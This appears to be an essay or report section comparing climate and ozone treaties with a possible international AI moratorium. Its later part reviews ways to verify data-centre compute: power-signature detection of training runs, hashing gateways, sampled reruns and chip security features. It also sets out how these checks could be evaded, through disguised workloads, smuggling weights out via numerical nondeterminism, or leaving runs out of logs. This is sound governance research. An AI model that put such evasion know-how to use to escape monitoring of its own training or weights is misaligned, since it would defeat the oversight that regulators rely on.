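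UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that rejected any language on fossil fuels and a larger group that would not accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out. The parties agreed on several narrower matters but postponed a decision on what features national climate pledges (NDCs) should have, although these pledges have been central to the Paris Agreement since 2015.

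### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 under Donald Trump and rejoined in February 2021 under Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received the notice. No other country has withdrawn, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never became parties.

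In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC, the convention underlying the Paris Agreement. This withdrawal takes a year as well, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the exit date. As of early December 2026, the country is therefore outside Paris but still formally in the convention.

Leaving the convention could be harder to reverse than leaving Paris, which Biden rejoined in 2021 without a Senate vote. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and experts disagree about whether a future president could rejoin it without another two-thirds vote, according to Sengupta in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*. Only members of the convention can join Paris, so the US would have to rejoin the convention first.

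When Trump's government withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, it also abandoned the Biden government's pledge to cut emissions by at least 61 per cent from their 2005 level by 2035. The country had cut them by 17 per cent by then. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, more than those of any other country, partly because coal power recovered.

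Nearly all other governments remained in the agreement at the time of the US withdrawal, including Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is a political ally of Trump. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) describes this as a sign of resilience. Countries also kept submitting new pledges, and the number of parties that had done so rose from 154 at the end of August 2026 to 167 by mid-November.

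Staying in a treaty that has no penalties is easy, so this is a fairly easy test to pass. But governments could also have used the American exit as an excuse to weaken their policies, and there was no general rush to do so. If governments held back because they feared others would free-ride, we might have expected more of them to react.

### Free-riding or domestic conflict

In a 2020 article called *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that theories of climate politics give free-riding far more weight than the evidence justifies. On their account, governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty discourages free-riding. In their view, policy changes when one side defeats the other in a domestic conflict. Coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry stand to lose from strict policies,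 while renewable energy firms and people worried about the climate stand to gain.

The American rejection of Kyoto shows why it is hard to separate worries about free-riding from domestic politics. Senators said they would not accept limits while China had none. This could reflect a worry about free-riding, but a senator from a coal state who cared only about protecting coal had good reason to say the same thing. Later events favour the domestic explanation. China accepted a target under Paris, though a weak one, and the United States still left twice. American policy changed in 2017, 2021 and 2025 because a different party had won the presidency.

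Canada's motives are less clear. Its government complained that Kyoto did not cover the two largest emitters, but it also had a growing oil industry to protect.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that Aklin and Mildenberger were wrong about what the theory of free-riding predicts, because a free-riding country need not copy what others do. In the example of the ten polluting countries, an outsider removes one unit of pollution however much the others remove. So a world of free-riders would still have some climate policies, and they would hardly respond to events abroad.

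Members of a successful treaty would respond to a departure by doing less themselves. No country reacted much when the United States left Paris, which may mean that most members were only doing what already suited them. Pledges like those of Russia and Turkey fit this explanation, which makes the agreement's survival weak evidence of cooperation.

The reply shows that the evidence is compatible with free-riding, but not that free-riding explains much of it. Some countries do much more than a free-rider would. Denmark emits about 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so its own cuts have almost no effect on the climate that Danes experience. Yet its legal target is to cut emissions by 70 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Danish voters may want this for moral reasons, and it may also help Danish companies that sell wind turbines.

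The United States is doing less than the theory of free-riding would predict. It suffers a substantial part of the world's climate damage, so even a selfish American government would restrain emissions a little. The Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open past their planned closure and ended tax credits for wind and solar power. Trump calls climate change a hoax, and someone who believes that sees no benefit in other countries' cuts to free-ride on. Domestic interests and beliefs seem to explain the differences between countries better than free-riding does, though free-riding may still help explain why the world's total effort is so low.

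If the same is true of AI, supporters of a moratorium should worry as much about elections and lobbying as about the design of the treaty. The costs would fall heavily on a few rich companies, their investors and their chip suppliers, and such groups are usually good at resisting rules. But there are far fewer AI engineers than coal miners, and many of those engineers have asked for a slower pace.

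Other countries responded calmly when the United States left the Paris Agreement, but they would probably not do so if the United States or China left an AI agreement. A country doesn't gain much by burning more coal when another country does. In the simple model of an AI race, however, a state does better by racing if its rival races. If either the United States or China left, the other would therefore have a strong reason to leave at once, whatever its voters thought of AI.

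### An AI Paris Agreement

Several writers have proposed Paris as a model for AI. In the most developed recent proposal, *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio praises the climate treaty as a "living framework" of voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and mutual pressure. She would add limits, testing and verification modelled on nuclear agreements, because political trust between the leading powers is weak.

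Her agreement would define frontier AI models and set the thresholds above which they need closer scrutiny. Developers would have to report serious incidents and protect their models' weights from theft. Independent testers would examine any system that could threaten areas such as cybersecurity or biological safety. Technical bodies would revise the rules as the technology changed, and political bodies would be "capable of imposing consequences" on those who ignored their commitments.

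The Paris Agreement lacks that last element. Palacio does not explain what body would impose consequences on the United States or China, or why they would accept one for AI after refusing one for the climate. Her proposal takes the pledges and the review cycle from the climate treaty, but the parts that would restrain a reluctant government come from nuclear arms control.

Harvard International Review is more cautious. It argues that a broad agreement could at least show that diplomacy is possible in a time of rivalry, but it also says Paris lets governments make weak pledges and free-ride. It reports that most experts who compare climate and AI recommend a more modest scientific body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to track the state of AI.

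Governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central promises aren't legally binding, and Perlo thinks negotiators won't have that long for AI. He wants them to start drafting binding limits now, before scientists agree on the danger, as climate negotiators did in the 1990s. He also warns them not to repeat the mistake of agreeing to terms that the United States would never ratify. These two pieces of advice are hard to follow together, since the US Senate has been least willing to accept binding limits.

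The main achievement of the Paris Agreement is that nearly every country joined. Wide membership would matter less for AI, because only a few countries can train the most advanced models, and an agreement would fail if even one of them stayed out, however many others signed. An AI agreement built on pledges would probably attract the United States and China if each could promise what its companies already planned to do. China's climate pledge suggests what such promises would look like. The parties could then comply fully while the most capable models kept improving as fast as before.

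A broken climate pledge also causes harm slowly. The increase in American emissions in 2025 was the largest of any country, but equalled only about 0.2 per cent of global emissions. The UN estimates that the entire American withdrawal will add 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century. The other parties have decades to persuade the United States to return, and they can partly make up for its absence by cutting their own emissions further.

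A secret training run would not give them that time. In about a month, a thousand H100 chips could reach the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the response window in Gan's main example is a year at most. Under a reporting cycle like that of Paris, a government could finish such a run, use the results and leave the treaty before its next report was due. The other parties also could not make up for the breach by training less.

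AI progress could also outpace the five-year cycle of pledges. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that needed computing at their upper limit when governments made their pledges would, by the next round, need too little to be monitored.

As solar panels get cheaper, governments can keep their climate promises at lower cost, and some now cut emissions mainly because clean power costs less. Progress in AI has the opposite effect, because it makes an agreement cheaper to break. A weak climate agreement can therefore become more effective over time, while a weak AI agreement would tend to become less so unless its members kept tightening it.

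Some parts of the Paris model could still be useful in AI agreements that fall short of a moratorium. Regular reports on large data centres, shared definitions and common tests would give governments practice in exchanging information, which would be worthwhile even without penalties. The US–China dialogue on testing methods is already a small step in this direction. Paris has also shown that most governments will eventually report on themselves, even if many are a year or two late.

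An AI pause would be harder to sustain through changes of American president than climate diplomacy, which survived the United States leaving the Paris Agreement in 2020, returning in 2021 and leaving again in 2026. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, so at least one American presidential election would fall within it. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to stop its own companies in return for a promise from a government that voters could replace before the pause ended, and it has already seen successive American presidents reverse the country's position on Paris.

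## The Montreal Protocol, trade penalties and independent measurement

The Montreal Protocol limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, nine years before voting 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto. The protocol's 198 parties include every member of the United Nations, and they have ended almost all production of the main gases it covers.

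The best-known chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010.

### Why every country joined

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost. The benefit estimates depend on guesses about cancer rates more than a century ahead, but the cuts would still be worth making if those estimates were ten times too high. A rich country could therefore justify most of the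 CFC phase-out by the benefits to itself, unlike the countries in the ten-country example.

Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low. Makers of spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbons, and most American ones already did, because the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, and many found that they could use water instead or skip the cleaning.

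A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The limits suited DuPont because it could expect to sell more expensive substitutes once its competitors had to give up CFCs too.

China and India had less reason to join. Their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators, and using CFCs was the cheapest way to make them. In 1990 the parties set up a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to alternatives. It has since received more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

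The treaty also restricts trade with non-members. It banned CFC imports from these countries starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. Members also stopped importing products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A developing country with no CFC factory would therefore lose its supply by staying out, but could go on buying for years if it joined. Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit for the treaty's success. He argues that the threat was credible because carrying it out benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

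The ban's effect is hard to judge because every country joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members, and members hardly ever had to carry out the threat. The order of events gives some evidence. The ban was in the text from the start, yet China and India waited for the fund before joining. People who think the ban worked usually cite South Korea, which depended on exports of electronics and cars and joined in 1992. More than 160 countries have joined the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the protocol to a newer family of refrigerants, although its trade ban doesn't start until 2033.

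The United States and Europe probably acted because substitutes were cheap and the domestic benefits were large. China and India followed in large part because of the fund. The trade ban seems to have mattered most for smaller countries that imported CFCs or exported products made with them.

An AI moratorium would also deal with few producers, since a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that manufacture them. Refusing to sell those chips to countries outside the agreement would resemble the Montreal ban more closely than Nordhaus's uniform tariff does. But the chip ban would have to overcome a much stronger temptation to defect than the CFC ban did. Refrigerators keep food just as cold without CFCs, whereas a company that stops training larger models has no substitute that would earn it as much, and its government has none that promises the same power.

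### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union is now trying trade pressure in climate policy. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the first policy to charge imports for the emissions from their production, according to the Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026). It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. For goods imported since January 2026, the importer owes a certificate for each ton of CO2, priced to follow the EU's carbon market. EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026) lists a price of €75.28 for the second quarter.

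The importer can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose that making a ton of steel emits two tons of CO2, so that the charge is about €150. If the exporting country has its own carbon price of €20, its government collects €40 and the EU collects €110. By raising its own price, that government can keep more of the money at home. (In practice the bill is lower for now, because European steelmakers still get many allowances free and the EU adjusts the charge to match.)

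No importer has yet paid for an EU carbon border certificate. The EU will start selling them in February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand in those they owe for 2026, according to Down To Earth's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*. The evidence so far therefore covers only how companies and governments behave when they expect a charge.

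Indian steelmakers expected the EU's carbon border charge to hurt their business. Chandan Steel in Gujarat told Down To Earth that some of its smaller European customers had disappeared, but another exporter said the charge had not yet significantly affected the industry. It isn't clear from customs figures how much effect the charge has had. EU imports of one common type of Indian steel rose from 89,641 tonnes in the first seven months of 2025 to 517,315 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs and Emissions Data Reshape European Procurement of Indian Steel* attributes the timing of these shipments to import quotas. Almost all the steel cleared customs in January, April and July, when new quotas opened. Imports in early 2025 had also been unusually low. Since July, steel outside the quota has faced a duty of 50 per cent, which can easily matter more than the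 carbon charge.

There is better evidence that the charge has changed policy abroad. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that sold more of the covered goods to the EU announced more carbon-pricing policies after the European Commission previewed the charge in 2019. One extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2 per cent. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, and the announced policies may still turn out to be weak.

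China has expanded its carbon market and Turkey has launched one, Aurora D'Aprile of the International Emissions Trading Association told AFP in a report carried by TerraDaily. She added that schemes like Turkey's had been in preparation for many years. The charge may have persuaded such governments to finish schemes they had already planned.

The EU's carbon border charge puts mild pressure on most countries. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, put its cost at no more than 1.2 per cent of any trading partner's exports to the EU, though it could be sizeable for iron, steel and aluminium. In an analysis described in Resources' *Carbon Borders and Global Signals*, Paola Rocchi finds that the charge directly cuts emissions by only 0.2 per cent. An exporter can also lower its bill without reducing its emissions by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere,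 which traders call resource shuffling.

On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products from 2028, mostly goods with a high steel or aluminium content. This would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The deal also strengthens the rules against shuffling. But *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) reports that the EU could suspend the charge for particular goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". It could also do so if prices in the EU kept rising. Exporters will notice that the EU can suspend the charge if it hurts European buyers.

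Retaliation has already defeated one European carbon charge. In 2012 the EU extended its carbon market to all flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from paying and held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government bar American airlines from paying. The EU exempted flights to other continents before the first bills were due. The border charge is now at roughly the same stage, and its first bills are due next year.

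The charge has met a more cooperative response so far, at least from China. In May 2026 China became a co-chair, with the European Commission, of a Brazilian-led group of countries that compare their carbon markets. The Global Climate Policy Project estimates that free allowances and other rules reduce the gap between European and Chinese carbon prices for steel from $75 a ton to about $35, so the two sides may be able to reach an agreement. The US government rejects the underlying policy, and the charge has not changed its position.

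### CFC-11 and the factories nobody reported

To impose trade penalties, governments have to know which countries are breaking the rules. Countries in the Montreal Protocol report how much of each gas they produce, and scientists can check the combined totals against measurements of the atmosphere.

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and a worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so scientists can measure how fast the total falls and work out how much people must still be emitting.

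Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed air from remote stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could explain part of the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested new emissions in the north, where most industry is. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases.

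The team estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or a quarter. They concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it. Measurements from the remote stations could not show who was responsible, because the gas is well mixed by the time it reaches them.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When air came from eastern China, the stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 that had grown since 2012. The researchers fed weather records into computer models of how pollution travels to find what emissions would produce those spikes. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong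 and Hebei, as the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

Increased emissions from China account for about 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect emissions.

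In 2018, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, in foam. The Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed some illegal plants.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) used the same two stations and put the region's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the average of about 7,200 before the rise. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes that year, returning to roughly their level before 2013.

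The violation therefore continued for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and for about another year before the main source was found and emissions fell. This was fast enough to limit the damage to the ozone layer, as EFCTC, a European industry body, noted that the extra gas had added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. But in Gan's main example, a secret AI programme could catch up in a fraction of that time.

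### HFC-23 and the destruction that did not show up

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A ton of HFC-23 warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a ton of CO2. Factories can burn HFC-23 instead of venting it. From 2015, China and India, which made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22, had programmes to make sure their factories burned it.

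In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues checked the reported destruction against air samples. If the reports had been accurate, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Emissions rose instead, and in 2018 they reached about 15,900 tonnes, the highest level on record at that time and equivalent to about 200 million tonnes of CO2.

A later study with data from Gosan found that HFC-23 emissions from eastern China had grown from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019, and that the region accounted for nearly half of the gap between reported and measured emissions. The known plants made enough HCFC-22 to explain the emissions, so hidden factories seemed unlikely to be the main cause. The known plants were probably destroying less HFC-23 than the official figures implied.

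This was not yet a breach of the treaty, because the Kigali Amendment's requirement to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable began only in 2020, and China joined in 2021. Measured emissions fell from about 17,000 tonnes in 2019 to about 14,000 in 2023, still several times what the reports implied. Researchers measured emissions from a Dutch factory and found that its equipment removed nearly all the gas, so the technology doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

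CFC-11 emissions fell within about a year of the first published evidence, while the gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions has lasted much longer. Inspectors could stop an illegal foam workshop from using CFC-11 by shutting it down. HFC-23 comes from large legal factories that gain nothing from burning it, so a government has to make them run expensive equipment every day and check that they do.

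### Methane alerts that go unanswered

Satellites can detect a methane leak within days and often trace it to a single well or pipeline. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so a large plume shows up in the sunlight reflected from the ground. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System, which began work in 2023, uses satellite images to notify the government and often the company responsible.

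Only 13 per cent of the methane alerts get any response, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (July 2026). The rate was about 12 per cent in October 2025, S&P Global reported. A government can respond without repairing the leak, simply by sending information about the site.

Some countries do much better, with 13 answering at least 80 per cent of major alerts by November 2026 and nine of those answering all of them, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Worldwide, the system had led to action on 46 large sources. Turkmenistan, which has some of the largest leaks, received 192 alerts in a year and responded to about 20 per cent. It has repaired eight leaks, according to National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*.

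The low rate is surprising because methane is the main part of natural gas, so a company that fixes a leak has more to sell. Some governments may have no official responsible for acting on the alerts. The International Energy Agency wrote a guide for them, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, which fits Chayes and Chayes' view that many failures come from a lack of capacity. But governments also face no penalty for ignoring the alerts.

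### What would have to be true of AI training

Outside measurement can stop a violation only if the violation leaves a physical trace. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so emissions from even a hidden workshop add to a global total that anyone can measure. AI training uses electricity and gives off heat, but it doesn't release a gas that spreads through the atmosphere, where a foreign laboratory could sample it. The nearest equivalent to the global total would be to compare the number of chips manufactured with the number governments declare, and that comparison depends on factory records.

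Someone outside the violator's control must also be able to measure the trace. South Korea and Japan could sample the wind without China's permission. A satellite can photograph a data centre without its owner's consent, and it may pick up other physical signs of a hidden one. But it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out generally requires access to the chips, the network or the company's records, which the government being checked could refuse.

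Then the source must be located. This was slow for CFC-11, and scientists knew that someone was cheating before they knew where. With AI, an intelligence agency would probably find a large data centre, which stays in one place, before it knew whether anything forbidden was happening there. A government accused of cheating could say that the data centre only serves customers, and the accuser might have no measurement to refute this.

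Finally, the government responsible must want to act. The foam makers were breaking Chinese law to save money on a chemical, and Beijing lost little by closing them. An AI company that trained a forbidden model without its government's knowledge might be in a similar position, and its government could have strong reasons to stop it. If the government itself had ordered the training, its rivals could learn of it through better measurement, but they would have to respond themselves.

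## Checking what declared data centres are computing

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says the chips are used only to answer customers' questions. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. That is the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips are computing as well as how many there are.

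In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the task of checking a known site into two questions: whether the declared work is what the operator says it is, and whether the chips also did undeclared work. They describe six largely independent ways to find out: security features on the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They expect that each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

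### Counting chips and watching the building

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already works this way. Each nuclear facility gives the agency an itemised list of the material on site, and inspectors compare the list with what they find.

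A data centre could list its chips, servers and networking equipment in the same way. Counting them needs no new technology, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the idea as hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

Between visits, seals on the racks could show whether anyone had removed or rewired a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof equipment is probably unachievable. Cameras could monitor the doors. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras around the world. Inspectors could also stay on site permanently, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

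With these methods, a foreign government could learn how many chips the site has, what kind they are and whether any have left. It would learn little about the computation, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or serving one. An inspector who could read the code and question the engineers would learn far more, but would also see the host's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes nearly ready for use. How well they would work depends on how many people a violator needs and how loyal those people are.

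Inspectors could also make large training runs harder by limiting the connections between chips. When groups of chips train a model together, they normally exchange a correction for every weight at each step. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, whereas a 1,000-token answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

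But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, so a limit that low would require smaller groups or additional checks. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

### Reading the power supply

In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause while they exchange results, then start again. The cycle takes about a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. Chips that serve customers handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use usually has no steady rhythm.

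Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong signal whose frequency shifts gradually between pieces. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings that contained no large training run. The meter needed only two readings a second.

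A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 per cent error rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into a single test, which raised false alarms at about 0.1 per cent of honest sites over a day. They also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective hid up to 73 per cent of individual recordings, but the combined test caught 87 per cent of these runs within a day. A small experiment on a real chip suggests that this disguise would also nearly double the computing needed to train an equally good model.

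The power recordings came from a simulation, however, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked the part that represents serving customers against a real data centre. The meter also detects training only by its rhythm, and some permitted work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have a similar one. An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate further, not proof of a breach.

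Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from real hardware, though on a much smaller scale. They put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured its power use ten million times a second. From 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, their classifier could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Kimpson and colleagues report that the method still worked against many disguises but not all, and that the four disguises tested reduced the chip's output by 28 to 69 per cent.

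*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own sensors instead. Kimpson and colleagues report that the method was 98.2 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. Inspectors would also have to trust readings from the operator's own hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines whether a chip's electric current matches the work its operator has declared, which is closer to the question a treaty inspector would ask.

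A meter on the whole building would mainly show how busy the site is and when. A probe on each chip could reveal more, because researchers showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a chip's power cables can reveal the structure of the neural network it is running. A host may therefore accept the building meter more readily.

### Recording what goes in and out

An operator who secretly trained a model would usually want to use it elsewhere, so inspectors could also monitor the site's external connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that all of this traffic would pass through. For each batch of data, the gateway would compute a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, and any change to the data changes the hash.

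The inspector would keep the hashes and the host would keep the data. Later the inspector could choose some hashes at random, and the host would have to present the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work had generated it. A host that had sent out a secret model disguised as ordinary customer traffic would then have to explain data that its declared work could not have generated.

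The design tries to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the host could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The gateway would also remove features of the traffic that could carry a hidden message, such as its exact timing. If this required random numbers, the two sides would generate them jointly so that neither could control them.

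The largest remaining gap is that a model's answers can vary slightly when someone repeats a computation. An inspector has to tolerate these small differences, so a host could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The same researchers report that DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

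Nobody has demonstrated the gateway in hardware yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 gigabits. However, existing equipment does similar jobs at that speed. The team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

A gateway at the edge of the site also can't detect training that stays inside. Detecting it would require taps on the links between chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved problems with these taps, including whether the light would still be strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

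### Rerunning a sample of the work

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could later retrieve a snapshot and ask the developer which run it came from. To test the answer, they could start from one saved set of weights, repeat the recorded steps on the same data, and check whether they reached the next saved set.

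Repeating all the work would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose the operator's log divides the site's work into segments, and 2 per cent of them are false. Each check has a 98 per cent chance of landing on an honest segment. The chance that 200 checks all land on honest segments is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so inspectors have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

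Checking two hundred segments is about as likely to detect falsification in a log of a million segments as in one of ten thousand, but it is much less likely to do so if the operator has falsified a smaller share of the log.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 200 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
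| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |

At the site with 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up almost 10 per cent of a month's work but only about 0.8 per cent of a year's. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would need about 380 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would need about 3,800. Inspectors should therefore base the number of checks on the smallest share of the site's work that a forbidden run could take up.

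All these figures are valid only if the log covers everything the chips did. An operator who left the forbidden run out of the log would pass every check. Inspectors would also have to estimate how much the chips could have computed and show that the declared work used nearly all of it. Researchers call this compute accounting. At the site with 10,000 chips, an error of 10 per cent in that estimate would leave room for a forbidden run every month. An estimate accurate enough to rule this out would be difficult to make, because chips rarely work at full speed and the shortfall depends on the task. Baker and colleagues list it among the problems that still need research.

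The figures also assume that inspectors recognise every false segment they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching the operator who falsified 2 per cent would fall from 98 to 87 per cent. If they recognised one in ten, it would fall to 33 per cent. Extra checks would not help if the operator had found a kind of forgery that always passed. Detecting such forgeries is another open problem.

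Honest sites can also fail checks. If small differences between computers caused 1 per cent of honest segments to fail, an honest site would fail about two checks in every 200. The operator must also commit to the log before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, and hashes make this possible.

### Chips that report on themselves, and a computer both sides trust

Some AI chips already have security features that could help. The H100 can check that it started up with approved software. It can also protect a computation from the machine's owner while producing a signed statement about the running code. Such features, known as confidential computing, might let an inspector learn what a chip had done without seeing the model or the data. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

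Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips isn't ready for use in a treaty. According to Ansari, it did not yet work across several chips at once, while a large training run uses hundreds or thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and that another four years would pass before enough data centres had them.

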